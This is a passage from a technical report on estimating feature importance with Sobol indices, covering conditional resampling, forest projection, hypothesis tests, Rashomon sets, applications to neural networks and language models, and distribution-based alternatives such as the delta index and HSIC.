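These two errors may not cancel, because the models come from separate training runs on different sets of features. Even in linear regression, each coefficient adds roughly σ²/n to the expected error, where σ² is the noise variance, so dropping a null feature slightly improves the model and the estimate averages about −σ²/n. With neural networks, two runs can end at different solutions, and the difference between their errors may be larger than the index.

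### Resampling the feature

*Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) presents Sobol-CPI, where CPI stands for conditional permutation importance. This method trains a model of the feature instead of a second model of the response.

1. Train f on all the features.
2. Train a second, simpler model to predict feature j from the other features.
3. For each test row, take this predicted value and add the prediction error of a randomly chosen other row.
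4. Repeat step 3 K times and average the predictions that f makes for the K new rows.
5. Subtract the error of f on the original rows from the error of these averages, and multiply by K/(K + 1).

For example, if the floor area predicted from the other features is 95 square metres and the randomly chosen house is 12 square metres smaller than its own predicted area, the new floor area is 83 square metres. The multiplication in step 5 removes the factor 1 + 1/K derived above.

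The method is useful when the features have simpler relations with one another than with the response. A penalised linear regression may then be enough for step 2, and its training data can include rows whose response is missing. Sobol-CPI still needs one such regression per feature, but these usually take much less compute to train than another copy of f.

Step 3 assumes that the prediction errors have the same distribution whatever values the other features take. Normally distributed features meet this condition. Floor area would violate it if it varied more among large houses than among small ones, and a yes-or-no feature would receive impossible values such as 0.7. An analyst can draw the feature another way, and most of the theory still applies.

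The main attraction of the method is a property called double robustness. If feature j is null, the estimate tends to zero when either the model or the sampler is right:

- If f ignores feature j, changing its value changes nothing, however bad the new values are.
- If the sampler draws from the true conditional distribution, a resampled row is statistically indistinguishable from a real one, response included, because a null feature has no link to the response beyond the other features. Even a poor f then has the same average error on both.

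Ordinary shuffling has only the first protection, which is why the forests in the last section could give null features positive scores. Refitting works only if the errors of two models cancel. In a linear model with normal features, the bias for a null feature shrinks like 1/n² with Sobol-CPI and like 1/n with refitting, so ten times as much training data cuts the bias by a factor of 100 with Sobol-CPI and 10 with refitting. These protections apply only to null features. The estimate for a feature that matters is accurate only if both the model and the sampler are accurate.

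The second protection also depends on K. If f has learned a spurious dependence on a null feature, averaging over many redraws removes it, so the averaged predictions are better than the originals and the estimate falls below zero. This bias does not arise with K = 1 because there is no averaging. Reyero Lobo and colleagues therefore suggest a small K for finding null features and a large K for measuring the importance of the others.

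The method was tested on 50 correlated normal features, five of which affected the response through interactions. The predictive model combined forests, boosting, a support vector machine and a penalised regression. Refitting and Sobol-CPI both converged to the true total index of a relevant feature, but refitting gave much more variable scores for the null features than Sobol-CPI did. The test somewhat favours Sobol-CPI, because linear regression is the correct model for step 2 when the features are normal.

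Reyero Lobo and colleagues found the same pattern in a broader comparison, using boosted trees and 5,000 simulated rows with ten features. Estimators of the total index agreed closely whether they refitted the model, resampled the feature or averaged it out. They also agreed on bicycle-rental data, where the refitting scores again varied more between runs. The true index is unknown for real data, so the agreement there shows only that the methods measure the same thing.

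### Projecting a forest

Bénard and colleagues designed Sobol-MDA for random forests. It removes feature j from the existing trees, so it needs neither a second forest nor a model of the features.

1. Send every row down each tree. At a split on feature j, send it both ways, so that it may end in several leaves.
2. For a row left out of the tree's training sample, find the training rows that ended in all the same leaves, and predict their average response.
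3. Average these predictions over the trees that did not train on the row.
4. Subtract the error of the original forest on its left-out rows from the error of these predictions, and divide by Var(Y).

Suppose a tree first separates houses older than 20 years from newer ones, then splits the newer houses at a floor area of 80 square metres and the older ones at 120. To remove age, we send every house both ways at the first split, so both cuts on floor area apply to all houses. A house of 100 square metres ends in both the leaf for newer houses above 80 and the leaf for older houses below 120. Its prediction is the average price of all training houses between 80 and 120 square metres, whatever their age. Geometrically, the method projects the tree's boxes onto the remaining features.

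An earlier algorithm by Scott Lundberg and colleagues, which computes Shapley values in tree ensembles, also sends rows down both sides of a split. But it keeps the original leaf averages and weights them by the share of training rows on each side, which is correct only when the features are independent. Bénard and colleagues compared the two algorithms on their five-feature example, where the permutation limits rank X1 and X2 first.

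| Feature | True total index | Sobol-MDA | Refitting | Earlier tree algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X3 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| X4 and X5 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.22 and 0.23 |

Sobol-MDA and refitting both recovered the true order, but the refitting scores varied two to four times as much between repetitions as the Sobol-MDA scores. The Sobol-MDA scores were all slightly low, as expected from a forest that misses part of the variance.

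The running time of Sobol-MDA does not grow with the number of features. Its weakness is that projection can divide the data into many small cells, up to 2^t for a tree with t leaves, and some may contain no training rows. When a new row falls into an empty cell, the algorithm goes back up the tree one level at a time until it reaches a cell that contains data.

Bénard and colleagues prove that the Sobol-MDA estimate converges to the total index, but only if the number of leaves in each tree grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of rows. For 1,000 rows, the base-2 logarithm is about 10, and trees in a forest normally have far more leaves than that. The evidence that Sobol-MDA works in practice is therefore mostly experimental.

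### Five relevant features among 200

The hardest of those experiments, described in the previous section, has 1,000 rows and 200 features. Each of the five relevant features is strongly correlated with 39 others that have no effect of their own. Bénard and colleagues tested Sobol-MDA, refitting and permutation importance using forests of 300 trees.

| Measure | Runs with the correct top five |
|---|---|
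| Sobol-MDA | 90% |
| Ishwaran–Kogalur permutation importance | 33% |
| Breiman–Cutler permutation importance | 0% |
| Refitting, as Williamson and colleagues implement it | 0% |

Refitting's failure is surprising because it estimates the same index as Sobol-MDA. Bénard and colleagues attribute the failure to the implementation, which splits the data several times, so each model is trained on fewer rows and each error is computed from fewer test rows. In the ranking they print, X1 comes first with 0.042, followed by seven null features with scores of 0.027 to 0.031. Sobol-MDA reuses one forest and one set of rows, so much of the noise cancels in the subtraction. The result is stronger evidence against heavy data splitting in small samples than against refitting itself.

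Sobol-MDA ranked the features correctly, but its values were far too low. The true total index, calculated from the correlations, is about 0.092 for X1 and 0.023 for each of the other four. The printed estimates are 0.035 for X1 and between 0.002 and 0.005 for the others. The forest has probably split on features correlated with the relevant ones so often that removing a relevant feature reduces its accuracy only slightly. In a setting like this, an analyst can use the order of the scores but should not read their values as shares of variance.

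Bénard and colleagues also tested the measures on two real datasets, about ozone and HIV. They repeatedly dropped the feature with the lowest score, retrained the forest and recorded its cross-validation error. Choosing which features to drop by Sobol-MDA gave more accurate small models than choosing by permutation importance, which inflates the scores of correlated features. The refitting method again did worst.

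### Testing whether an index is zero

An estimate of 0.002 may come from a feature with a weak effect or one with no effect. An ordinary confidence interval cannot distinguish between the two because the total index depends on the square of the feature's effect.

In a linear model, the numerator of the total index is β² times the variance of feature j given the others. If the estimated coefficient is β + e, where e is a small random error, its square is β² + 2βe + e². When β is not zero, the error is mostly 2βe, which follows a bell curve like e, and the standard formula for the interval uses the spread of this term. When β is zero, the term disappears and the formula gives a spread that shrinks towards zero. The remaining error, e², is skewed and never negative. The usual 95% interval can therefore be much too narrow and can exclude zero for a null feature far more than 5% of the time. Flexible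 models have the same problem, whether we refit or resample.

Williamson and colleagues propose measuring the errors of the full and smaller models on separate parts of the data. Each error then has its own sampling noise, which doesn't vanish when the index is zero. But this noise no longer cancels when one error is subtracted from the other, so the estimated difference is less precise. In simulations by Reyero Lobo and colleagues with 100 features, a quarter of them relevant, the split version detected few relevant features, and its false-positive rate fell to the intended 5% only with a large sample.

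Verdinelli and Wasserman instead widen the interval by the standard deviation of the response divided by √n, which is safe but can make the interval wider than necessary. Because the bias of Sobol-CPI shrinks faster, Reyero Lobo and colleagues widen the interval by less, and with K = 1 this gave the most powerful test in the same simulations. The faster rate comes from the linear case, so it may not hold for complicated models.

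We can also skip the interval and compare losses row by row. For each test row, we record the loss of f before and after resampling feature j. If the feature is null and the sampler is correct, neither loss tends to be larger, which we can check with a standard paired test such as Wilcoxon's. This works at any sample size. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that a faulty sampler raises the false-positive rate by at most the distance between the estimated and true distributions of the resampled column. With a distance of 0.03, a test at the 5% level would therefore flag a null feature at most 8% of the time. The guarantee assumes that the feature is independent of the response given the other features. A total index of zero is a weaker condition because, as Du and colleagues note, it concerns only the average response.

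Reyero Lobo and colleagues compared these tests on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, to which they added an artificial null feature computed from the real ones plus noise. The test with a widened interval selected no features. The paired test detected relevant features and controlled false positives, even when the artificial feature was strongly correlated with the real ones.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues know of no fully valid test for ordinary permutation importance. A simple t-test produces too many false positives when features are highly correlated. Taking the top ten features of any ranking cannot replace a test, because it does not control how many of them are null.

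### When equally good models disagree

The methods so far start from a single fitted model or training procedure, but a dataset often supports many models that predict equally well using different features. Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. In the example at the start of this section, f = 1.9·X1 and f = 1.9·X2 both explain 95% of the variance, but they rank the two features in opposite order.

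*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) shows how large the effect can be for small decision trees. It compares the importance ranking from the single best tree with the ranking from 10,000 near-optimal trees, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The correlation was 0.71 on a diabetes dataset, 0.02 on the anneal dataset and −0.22 on a bank dataset. When the best 100 trees replaced the single best tree, the correlations rose to 0.89, 0.59 and 0.64.

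We can report a range of importance values. In *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025) collect every model whose loss is below a threshold and report the lowest and highest importance among them, with a margin for sampling error. They set the threshold high enough to allow for unrecorded features, because each possible value of those features gives a different function of the recorded ones, and the set of models has to include all of these functions.

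Data on loan defaults illustrate the need for this. When the percentage of a borrower's accounts that carry a balance was the only feature, the interval for its importance lay above zero, but it included zero after other features were added. The interval for an external risk score stayed above zero throughout. The experiments use a form of permutation importance, though the method also works with other measures. In practice, the method is limited because the user has to guess how much the unrecorded features matter, which can't be estimated from the data, and because software can list all the good models only for simple types such as small trees.

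We can also combine the models by averaging their predictions and computing the importance once, as Paillard and colleagues recommend. Earlier work instead computed the importance of a feature in each model and averaged the scores. Averaging the scores makes them less variable, but it doesn't remove the bias from each model's excess error. For example, if two models miss m by +1 and −1 on the same row, the average of their squared errors is 1, but the average of their predictions has no error.

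For refitting with squared error, they derive that averaging predictions multiplies the part of the error that comes from the models by

ρ + (1 − ρ)/B,

where B is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between their outputs. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 cut this error to 55% of its former size. At a correlation of 0.9 the figure is 91%, so the models have to differ for the averaging to help.

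The benefit of averaging predictions before computing scores also depends on the measure. Refitting compares two separately trained models, whose excess errors do not cancel. On three simulated benchmarks with 20 features and 512 rows, averaging the predictions of neural networks first made refitting scores more accurate and better at separating relevant features from null ones. Conditional resampling uses the same model for both terms of the subtraction, so most of the excess error cancels, and the order of averaging made a negligible difference in the experiments.

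Paillard and colleagues then predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants of the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They kept the 50 of 2,922 proteins most strongly associated with the response and trained ten boosted-tree models. The combined model explained 62% of the variance, while the individual models averaged 54%. Both ways of averaging identified known markers of body fat, such as leptin. Only the combined model gave clearly positive scores to two proteins that bind insulin-like growth factors, while the error bars on their averaged individual scores largely overlapped zero. Other research links one of these two proteins to protection against obesity.

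The biology makes those two findings plausible, but the true indices are unknown. The ten models' settings also varied widely, with learning rates from 0.01 to 1, so some of the models were probably poor, which would make combining them look especially useful. A combined model is a better estimate of m, so its indices are useful for studying how the inputs affect the outcome in the real world. A bank that uses only one of the ten models would still need to compute that model's indices.

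## What have Sobol indices shown about neural networks?

Researchers who study neural networks have computed Sobol indices for columns of a data table, but also for regions of an image, words in a review, concepts inside a network and training settings. Portone and colleagues computed them for more than 10,000 weights. In many of these studies the analyst creates the random variation, so the meaning of an index depends on what varies and how.

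### Features in a table

The most direct approach treats a network like any other fitted model. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) defines first-order, pairwise and total indices for networks and uses a diabetes dataset with eight features, including blood glucose, body mass index and age. The indices can be computed for the network's prediction, to show what changes it, or for its mean squared error, to show what affects the network's accuracy.

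Missing values in the data also make the choice of input distribution important. Three of the five patients listed in the paper have an insulin value of 0, and one has a skin thickness of 0, which must mean that nobody took the measurement. A design that samples every column over its whole range would treat these zeros as very low readings. Insulin could then get a high index because the network has learned what a missing value implies.

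### Regions of an image

Fel and colleagues keep one image fixed and vary how much of it they show the network. A pixel's index over a whole dataset would be hard to interpret, because the same position may show sky in one photograph and a dog in the next.

1. Divide the image into an 11×11 grid, which gives 121 regions.
2. Draw an independent random number between 0 and 1 for each region. Together these numbers form a mask.
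3. Fade each region towards a baseline colour, such as black. A region with mask value M becomes M × original + (1 − M) × baseline.
4. Query the network's score for one class on many masked copies, and estimate the total index of each mask value with Jansen's formula.

The random inputs are the 121 mask values, not the pixels. These values are independent by design, even when neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so the variance shares add up properly. But the indices explain only one prediction under this kind of masking, not what the network relies on across its data. The masked copies also look unlike ordinary photographs, so the network may have to extrapolate, as it does with permutation importance.

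With N = 32 rows per table, the method takes 32 × 123 = 3,936 queries per image. RISE, an alternative method that averages random on/off masks weighted by the scores they produce, used 8,000.

Fel and colleagues compared the methods by turning the pixels of 2,000 images grey, starting with the pixels ranked most important, and tracking the network's confidence. A lower deletion score means that the confidence fell faster, which suggests a better ranking.

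| Ranking method | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total Sobol index | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
| First-order Sobol index | 0.170 | 0.147 | 0.129 | 0.143 |
| RISE | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.093 |
| Masking one region at a time | 0.350 | 0.357 | 0.252 | 0.357 |
| Random order | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.137 |

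In the deletion test, where lower scores are better, total indices beat RISE on all four networks with half the queries, though by small margins. Integrated gradients, which needs access to the network's internals, did better on three of the four. On ResNet50V2, the Sobol method still scored 0.123 with 1,968 queries, but worsened to 0.151 with 492. The deletion test is also close to the method's definition of importance, since both measure how the network's score changes when parts of the image disappear.

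Fel and colleagues attribute the gap between total and first-order indices to interactions between regions, but sampling noise probably contributes too. The 121 first-order indices sum to at most 1, so they average at most 0.008, while each estimate from 32 random rows has a standard error of about 0.25 if the scores are roughly normal. Much of this error is the same for every region and does not affect the ranking, but the rest is several times larger than a typical index. On two networks, the first-order ranking did worse than a random order, as we might expect from noise. Estimates of small total indices are much more precise because their errors shrink along with the index.

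Polynomial chaos is an alternative when there are few inputs. With 121 regions as inputs, a polynomial of degree two already has 7,503 terms, nearly twice the number of queries above. *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos* (2025) computes indices for image classifiers from the coefficients of a polynomial chaos surrogate. Its "total Sobol index" is a term's variance before division by the total variance, not the total index defined in this report.

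### How the mask changes the answer

If a region is already black and the baseline is black, M × original + (1 − M) × baseline is black for every M. The region's index is then exactly zero, even if the network recognised a black cat there. A grey baseline could reveal the cat's effect, but grey objects would then have an index of zero. Blurring, another option, keeps most of a region's colour and removes detail, so a network that relies mainly on colour may show little sensitivity to it.

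A Sobol index also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a region raises or lowers the score. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, masking the dog may raise the score for "cat", which gives the dog a high index for that class. Fel and colleagues tried multiplying each total index by +1 or −1, depending on whether covering the region lowers or raises the score. They checked how often the highest-scoring pixel lay inside the right object in Pascal VOC photographs, which often contain several objects. Adding the sign raised the rate from 87.7% to 89.8% for one network but lowered it from 89.6% to 86.7% for another. It also made the deletion scores worse on all four networks in the table.

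For text, Fel and colleagues made the masks binary, keeping a word if its mask value was above 0.5 and removing it otherwise. They used these masks to explain how two networks classify film reviews as positive or negative. On BERT, a language model, unsigned and signed Sobol indices had deletion scores of 0.662 and 0.598 (lower is better). Both did better than the gradient methods, which scored 0.682 or more, but worse than removing one word at a time, which scored 0.531. Removing one word at a time also scored best on the second network.

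The threshold explains much of this result. Masking half the words often removes all the evidence for the prediction. With a threshold of 0.05, which removes about one word in twenty, the Sobol method scored 0.527 on BERT, about the same as removing single words.

The threshold can change the indices even when the classifier stays the same. Suppose a classifier responds to the phrase "not bad" only when both words are present. If the mask keeps each word independently with probability p, each word has a first-order index of p/(1 + p) and a total index of 1/(1 + p). At p = 0.5 these are 0.33 and 0.67, so a third of the variance comes from the interaction. At p = 0.95 they are 0.49 and 0.51, and the interaction almost disappears. With such light masking, the other word is nearly always present, so each word seems to act alone.

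### Ranking concepts inside a network

A heat map locates the important regions but doesn't show what the network detects in them. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) applies total indices to concepts extracted from the network's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next.

1. Collect images that the network assigns to one class, cut random crops from them, and record one layer's activations for each crop.
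2. Factorise the table of activations into two smaller tables with no negative entries, U and W. Each crop's activations are then approximately a weighted sum of a few patterns, which serve as the concepts. W holds the patterns and U holds the weights.
3. Multiply each concept's weights by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuild the activations, and run the remaining layers.
4. Compute each concept's total index from the changes in the output.

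People can then look at the crops with the highest weights and name the concept. In one example, a network mistook an astronaut on the Moon for a shovel. The two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants, both common in photographs of people shovelling.

This calculation doesn't require random sampling if the layer feeds directly into a linear classifier and the output is the raw class score. Each concept then adds a fixed contribution multiplied by its mask value, so there are no interactions and each index is proportional to the square of the contribution. A concept that contributes twice as much as another gets four times the index. Squaring keeps the concepts in the same order by size of contribution, but makes the largest contributions look more dominant than they are in the class score.

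An older method, TCAV, scores concepts by how steeply the output changes in the concept's direction. In tests on more than 100,000 images, Fel and colleagues found that removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices lowered the class score faster than removing them in TCAV order. They also tested whether the explanations help people predict the network's decisions on new images. When telling huskies from wolves, people with the explanations were 1.53 times as accurate as people without any, compared with 1.34 times for the best heat map. For classifying leaves, the ratios were 1.15 and 1.13. For two kinds of fox, people did slightly worse with the explanations (0.87), and no other method helped either. These tests evaluated the whole explanation, including the extracted concepts and their locations in the image, so they don't isolate the benefit of the Sobol ranking.

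The rebuilt activations only approximate the real ones, and their errors carry over to the indices. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) ran a network's classifier on CRAFT's reconstructed activations for images the network had classified correctly. Accuracy for the class "train" fell from 100% to 40%, so the indices for that class describe a network that often makes a different prediction from the original.

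Their remedy, FACE, keeps the Sobol ranking but adds a penalty to the factorisation for differences between the class probabilities computed from the original and rebuilt activations. On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-34 network, a measure of how much accuracy drops as the top concepts are removed was 0.75 with CRAFT and 0.89 with FACE. The top-ranked concept for "rabbit" was the head with CRAFT and the fur with FACE, although both methods used the same network and the same index. A concept's index can therefore be accurate and still depend heavily on how the analyst divided the activations into concepts. Bhusal and colleagues have not tested whether FACE's concepts help people understand the network, and the method currently works only for convolutional networks.

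### Attributes in a prompt

For language models, the inputs can be facts stated in a prompt. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), Cyberey, Ji and Evans turned 1,000 German loan applications into text and asked four models whether each applicant was a good or bad credit risk. The output was the probability of "bad", and the inputs were attributes such as credit history and savings.

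They used Sobol indices to check whether steering, their main method, had side effects. Steering changes a model's internal representation of gender to see how its decision shifts. This could also disturb how the model uses other attributes, so they compared first-order indices before and after steering. Steering moved the five largest indices in each model by at most 0.01. Stating the applicant's gender in the prompt moved them by up to 0.02, and adding a first name moved them by up to 0.07.

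Small changes in these indices are reassuring but not conclusive. An intervention that raised every applicant's risk by the same amount would leave all the indices unchanged, and first-order indices don't show changes in interactions. The values also need caution. For Llama 3.1, the top five are 0.33 for credit history, 0.28 for employment duration, 0.18 for the checking account, 0.16 for savings and 0.10 for the instalment rate. These add up to 1.05, probably because of the correlations between attributes that Cyberey and colleagues mention.

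The inputs can also be properties of the text as a whole. *A Mechanism and Optimization Study on the Impact of Information Density* (2026) examined two models that find names in user-written text. Both Sobol indices and the Morris method ranked information density as the most influential structural feature. The two analyses used the same data and models, so their agreement is weak evidence that density matters as much with other data or models.

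Many tools for language models do not use variance. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025), for example, makes a small change to one token (a word or part of a word) and measures how the distribution of answers shifts, which accounts for the randomness in a model's answers. But this measure is local and changes one position at a time, so it can miss pairs of tokens that matter only together.

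### Components of a language model

*Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) varies the internal parts of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between words, and an MLP block, which processes each word's representation separately. Each block adds a vector to a running total, from which the model predicts the next word. The paper covers all 24 blocks of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, and all 56 blocks of the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B.

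The output is the model's score for the correct next word minus its score for a wrong one. For each block, they make two changes at the position where the model gives its answer:

- In a swap, they replace the block's vector with the one it produces for another prompt.
- In a deletion, they replace the vector with zeros.

The index for each change is the average squared difference in the output divided by twice the output's variance, as in Jansen's formula. Subtracting the deletion index from the swap index gives a positive result when the wrong content does more damage than no content.

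Suppose a block adds a number to the output whose variance across prompts is 1. A swap causes an average squared change of 2, whatever the mean. A deletion causes an average squared change of 1 plus the squared mean, which is 1 if the mean is 0 and 10 if the mean is 3. The difference, swap minus deletion, is therefore positive when the variance exceeds the squared mean, whereas ordinary importance scores do not separate the varying part of the block's contribution from the constant part.

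Guo and colleagues used 500 pairs of prompts for each of three tasks: recalling facts, working out which person a sentence refers to, and continuing a repeated pattern. In GPT-2 small, the first MLP block had the highest swap index for facts, 0.181, and a deletion index of about 0.078. Three standard methods ranked it only 9th to 13th. When the model completed "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", a swap with a prompt about the Cologne Carnival moved the correct answer from first place to 95th. A block's role depends on the task. On the task about people, the first MLP block had a negative difference, and the attention block in the tenth layer had the largest positive one.

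A further experiment tested what information the blocks carry. For the first MLP block, the swap index was 0.214 when the two prompts differed in both subject and relation (such as "is owned by"). It fell to 0.081 when they shared the relation, but only to 0.172 when they shared the subject. The tenth layer's attention block showed the opposite pattern: its index fell from 0.067 to 0.014 when the subject was the same. This is the strongest evidence in the study because it compares swaps with other swaps and shows which difference between the prompts matters.

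The difference between swaps and deletions is harder to interpret. Replacing the first MLP block's vector with random noise also gave a higher index (0.101) than deleting it, although noise carries no content. Guo and colleagues also replaced the vector with its average over many prompts, and the swap index was higher than the index for this replacement too, but that is almost guaranteed. In the simple additive example, a random replacement causes twice the average squared change that replacement with the mean does, for the same reason that the versions of permutation importance differ by a factor of two.

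The average replacement also ranked the first MLP block first, so the difference between swapping and deleting may not fully explain the disagreement with standard methods. The disagreement may come partly from averaging signed changes, which can cancel, instead of squared ones.

Guo and colleagues tested the rankings by keeping only the highest-ranked blocks of GPT-2 small and setting the rest to zero at the answer position. The full model chose the right answer for 91.2% of facts. With two blocks, it did so for 70.0% when they ranked blocks by the swap index and 57.4% when they used the average drop after deletion. With four blocks, the deletion ranking did slightly better, 78.0% against 75.4%, and with eight the two were about equal.

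These numbers are not Sobol indices in the strict sense, because the blocks depend on one another and a vector of zeros is not a random draw. They can exceed 1, and Guo and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model is in an unnatural state and exclude such blocks. But a value below 1 doesn't prove that a swap was realistic. In Qwen, the largest swap index for facts belonged to the first attention block, where deletion did even more damage, so the main result holds only partly for that model. All the experiments use single-token answers and changes at one position.

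### Hyperparameters

Variance decomposition can also show which training settings matter. In 2014, Frank Hutter, Holger Hoos and Kevin Leyton-Brown introduced an efficient method for this, usually called functional ANOVA. The inputs are hyperparameters, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the number of layers, and the output is the trained model's performance.

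Testing each new combination of settings would mean training another network, so the method fits a random forest to the results of earlier training runs. Each tree divides the space of settings into boxes and predicts one value for each box. To average over all the other hyperparameters, the method weights each prediction by the share of the space its box covers. This gives the forest's main effects and pairwise interactions exactly, without random sampling. Hutter and colleagues found that a few hyperparameters accounted for most of the variation in performance, even when there were many. The open-source tuning library Optuna includes the method, so users can compute these importances from runs they already have.

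Sobol indices depend on the range of the inputs. Suppose a fifth of the learning rates make training fail, with 10% accuracy. With the rest, a shallow network reaches 88% and a deep one 92%, and half the runs use each depth. The learning rate then has a first-order index of 0.997 and depth has one of 0.002. If the range includes only learning rates that work, depth accounts for all the variance.

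## When is variance the wrong measure of importance?

Variance summarises a distribution in one number, the average squared distance from the mean. Some important effects hardly change this number, and very different effects can change it by the same amount. Researchers have therefore proposed measures that compare whole distributions, focus on extreme outcomes or average the model's slopes.

### What a variance share can hide

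A feature can change the spread of the response without changing its average. In a counterexample that Reyero Lobo and colleagues take from Ewald and colleagues, Y is normal with mean X1 and variance X2, so X2 has a total index of zero. But the chance that Y exceeds X1 by more than 3 is 0.1% when X2 is 1 and 16% when X2 is 9. An insurer who pays out only for large values of Y would want to know X2.

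The effect disappears because nobody records the noise. A simulation would usually draw the noise as another input, as in Y = X1 + √X2·Z, where Z is standard normal. If X1 has variance 1 and X2 is equally likely to be 1 or 9, the output variance is 6 and X2 has a total index of 1/6, all from its interaction with Z.

Variance can also understate the importance of a feature whose effect is large but rare. Suppose the output is a standard normal feature plus an independent jump of 10 that occurs with probability 0.001. The jump has a variance of 100 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.1, so its Sobol index is 0.1/1.1, about 9%. Yet the jump occurs in more than 99.9% of the outputs above 5. The index is hard to estimate, too. With 1,000 rows per table, the column-swapping design gives the jump a total index of exactly zero in about 14% of runs, because no swap in those runs changes whether the jump occurs.

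Variance shares also don't show the sign or shape of an effect. The indices of f and −f are identical, and an effect that rises steadily can have the same variance as one that rises and then falls. The main-effect curve fj shows both sign and shape, so it is worth plotting next to the index.

### Comparing whole distributions

Da Veiga (2013), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis with Dependence Measures*, describes a general way to measure the importance of feature j. We compare the distribution of the output when feature j is fixed at some value with the original distribution, then average the difference over the values of feature j. If we compare only the means, using their squared difference, we get Var(E[f(X)|Xj]), the numerator of the first-order Sobol index.

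Emanuele Borgonovo's delta index, from 2007, compares the entire density curves instead:

delta = ½ · E[ ∫ |p(y) − p(y given Xj)| dy ].

This is half the area between the two curves, averaged over the values of feature j. It lies between 0 and 1 and is zero only if the output is independent of that feature.

For example, suppose a yes-or-no feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The response is uniform between −1 and 1 when the feature is 0, and uniform between −3 and 3 when it is 1. The average response is zero either way, so the feature explains none of the variance. The overall density of the response is 1/3 between −1 and 1, and 1/12 on the outer parts. When the feature is 0, the density is 1/2 between −1 and 1 and zero elsewhere, so the area between this density and the overall one is 2 × 1/6 + 4 × 1/12 = 2/3. The area is the same when the feature is 1, so delta, which is half the average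 area, is 1/3.

Delta does not change if we transform the output in a way that preserves its order. Taking the logarithm of the product model 4·X1·X2 removed its interaction and changed its Sobol indices, but would not change delta.

These indices require estimating densities, which takes more data than estimating means. *The f-Sensitivity Index* (2015) notes that they are generally harder to compute than variance-based ones, and that there is no agreement on the best distance between two densities. Da Veiga shows that another choice of distance gives mutual information, the amount of information the feature carries about the output.

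Delta does not help with rare effects either. It is only 0.002 for the jump of 10, because it measures how much probability moves, regardless of how far.

### Kernel measures of dependence

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures whether rows with similar values of a feature also tend to have similar outputs. It scores how similar two values are with a function called a kernel. A Gaussian kernel, for instance, gives 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. HSIC does not require estimating densities.

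1. For n rows, compute an n × n table of similarities between the feature's values, and another between the outputs.
2. From each entry, subtract the averages of its row and its column, then add back the average of the whole table.
3. Multiply the two tables entry by entry and average the products.

With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, the true value is zero exactly when the feature and the output are independent. The method works on stored samples, and the number of model runs need not grow with the number of features. With other kernels, the output can also be a category, a curve or a map.

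Da Veiga tested several such measures on a version of the Ishigami function, using samples of 200 runs. The first-order index of X3 was negligible, since X3 acts only through an interaction, but all the distribution-based and kernel measures detected its influence. Distance correlation, a close relative of HSIC, closely matched the total indices, which took 600 runs to estimate. *New improvements in the use of dependence measures for sensitivity analysis* (2014) also found that these measures react more strongly to interactions than Sobol indices do. It recommends them, together with tests of independence, when there are few runs or many inputs.

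Delta and HSIC can still miss interactions completely. In the exclusive-or example, the response is yes half the time whatever value either feature takes, so each feature has a delta and an HSIC of zero, while its total Sobol index is 1. HSIC did detect X3 in the Ishigami function, because X3 changes the spread of the output. Da Veiga describes a remedy that adds features to a group one at a time and keeps those that increase the group's dependence with the output.

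HSIC values are also hard to interpret as amounts. *Sensitivity Analyses of a Multi-Physics Long-Term Clogging Model For Steam Generators* (2024) notes that the standard version has no equivalent of the Sobol decomposition, so it cannot separate interactions from main effects. Larsen and Alexanderian (2026), in *A new kernel-based approach for the global sensitivity analysis of models*, add that HSIC can fall when a group gains an input, whereas a closed Sobol index never does. They propose first-order and total indices based on HSIC that are meant to be easier to interpret, including for correlated inputs.

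### Quantiles and thresholds

Someone who cares about extreme outcomes can choose a measure that targets them. Da Veiga summarises a proposal by Jean-Claude Fort and colleagues, which starts from a loss function. We find the single guess for the output that has the lowest expected loss, then let the guess depend on feature j and measure how much the expected loss falls. Dividing this fall by the original expected loss gives an index between 0 and 1.

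With squared error, the best guess is the mean, and the resulting index is the first-order Sobol index. To study the 95% quantile, which the output exceeds 5% of the time, we use a loss of 0.95 for each unit by which the guess is too low and 0.05 for each unit by which it is too high. This loss is smallest on average when the guess is the 95% quantile.

The choice of target can reverse the ranking. These are the values for the standard normal feature and the jump of 10:

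| Measure | Jump | Normal feature |
|---|---|---|
| First-order Sobol index of the output | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Delta | 0.002 | 1 |
| Index for the median | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Index for the 99.95% quantile | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| First-order Sobol index of the event "output above 5" | over 0.999 | under 0.001 |

The measure in the last row still uses variance, but it replaces the output with a variable that is 1 when the output exceeds 5 and 0 otherwise. The measures in the last two rows need many runs because most runs give little information about the tail. Among 10,000 outputs, only about five lie above the 99.95% quantile.

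Da Veiga applied HSIC to the event that the Ishigami function exceeds 10 and found that X3 ranked first, as Fort and colleagues had also found. By contrast, the total Sobol indices for this version of the function rank X1 first, at 0.71, followed by X3 at 0.31 and X2 at 0.29. X3 matters most for the event because the terms without it add up to at most 6, so the output can exceed 10 only if X3 lies in the outermost fifth of its range.

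### Slopes and an upper bound on the total index

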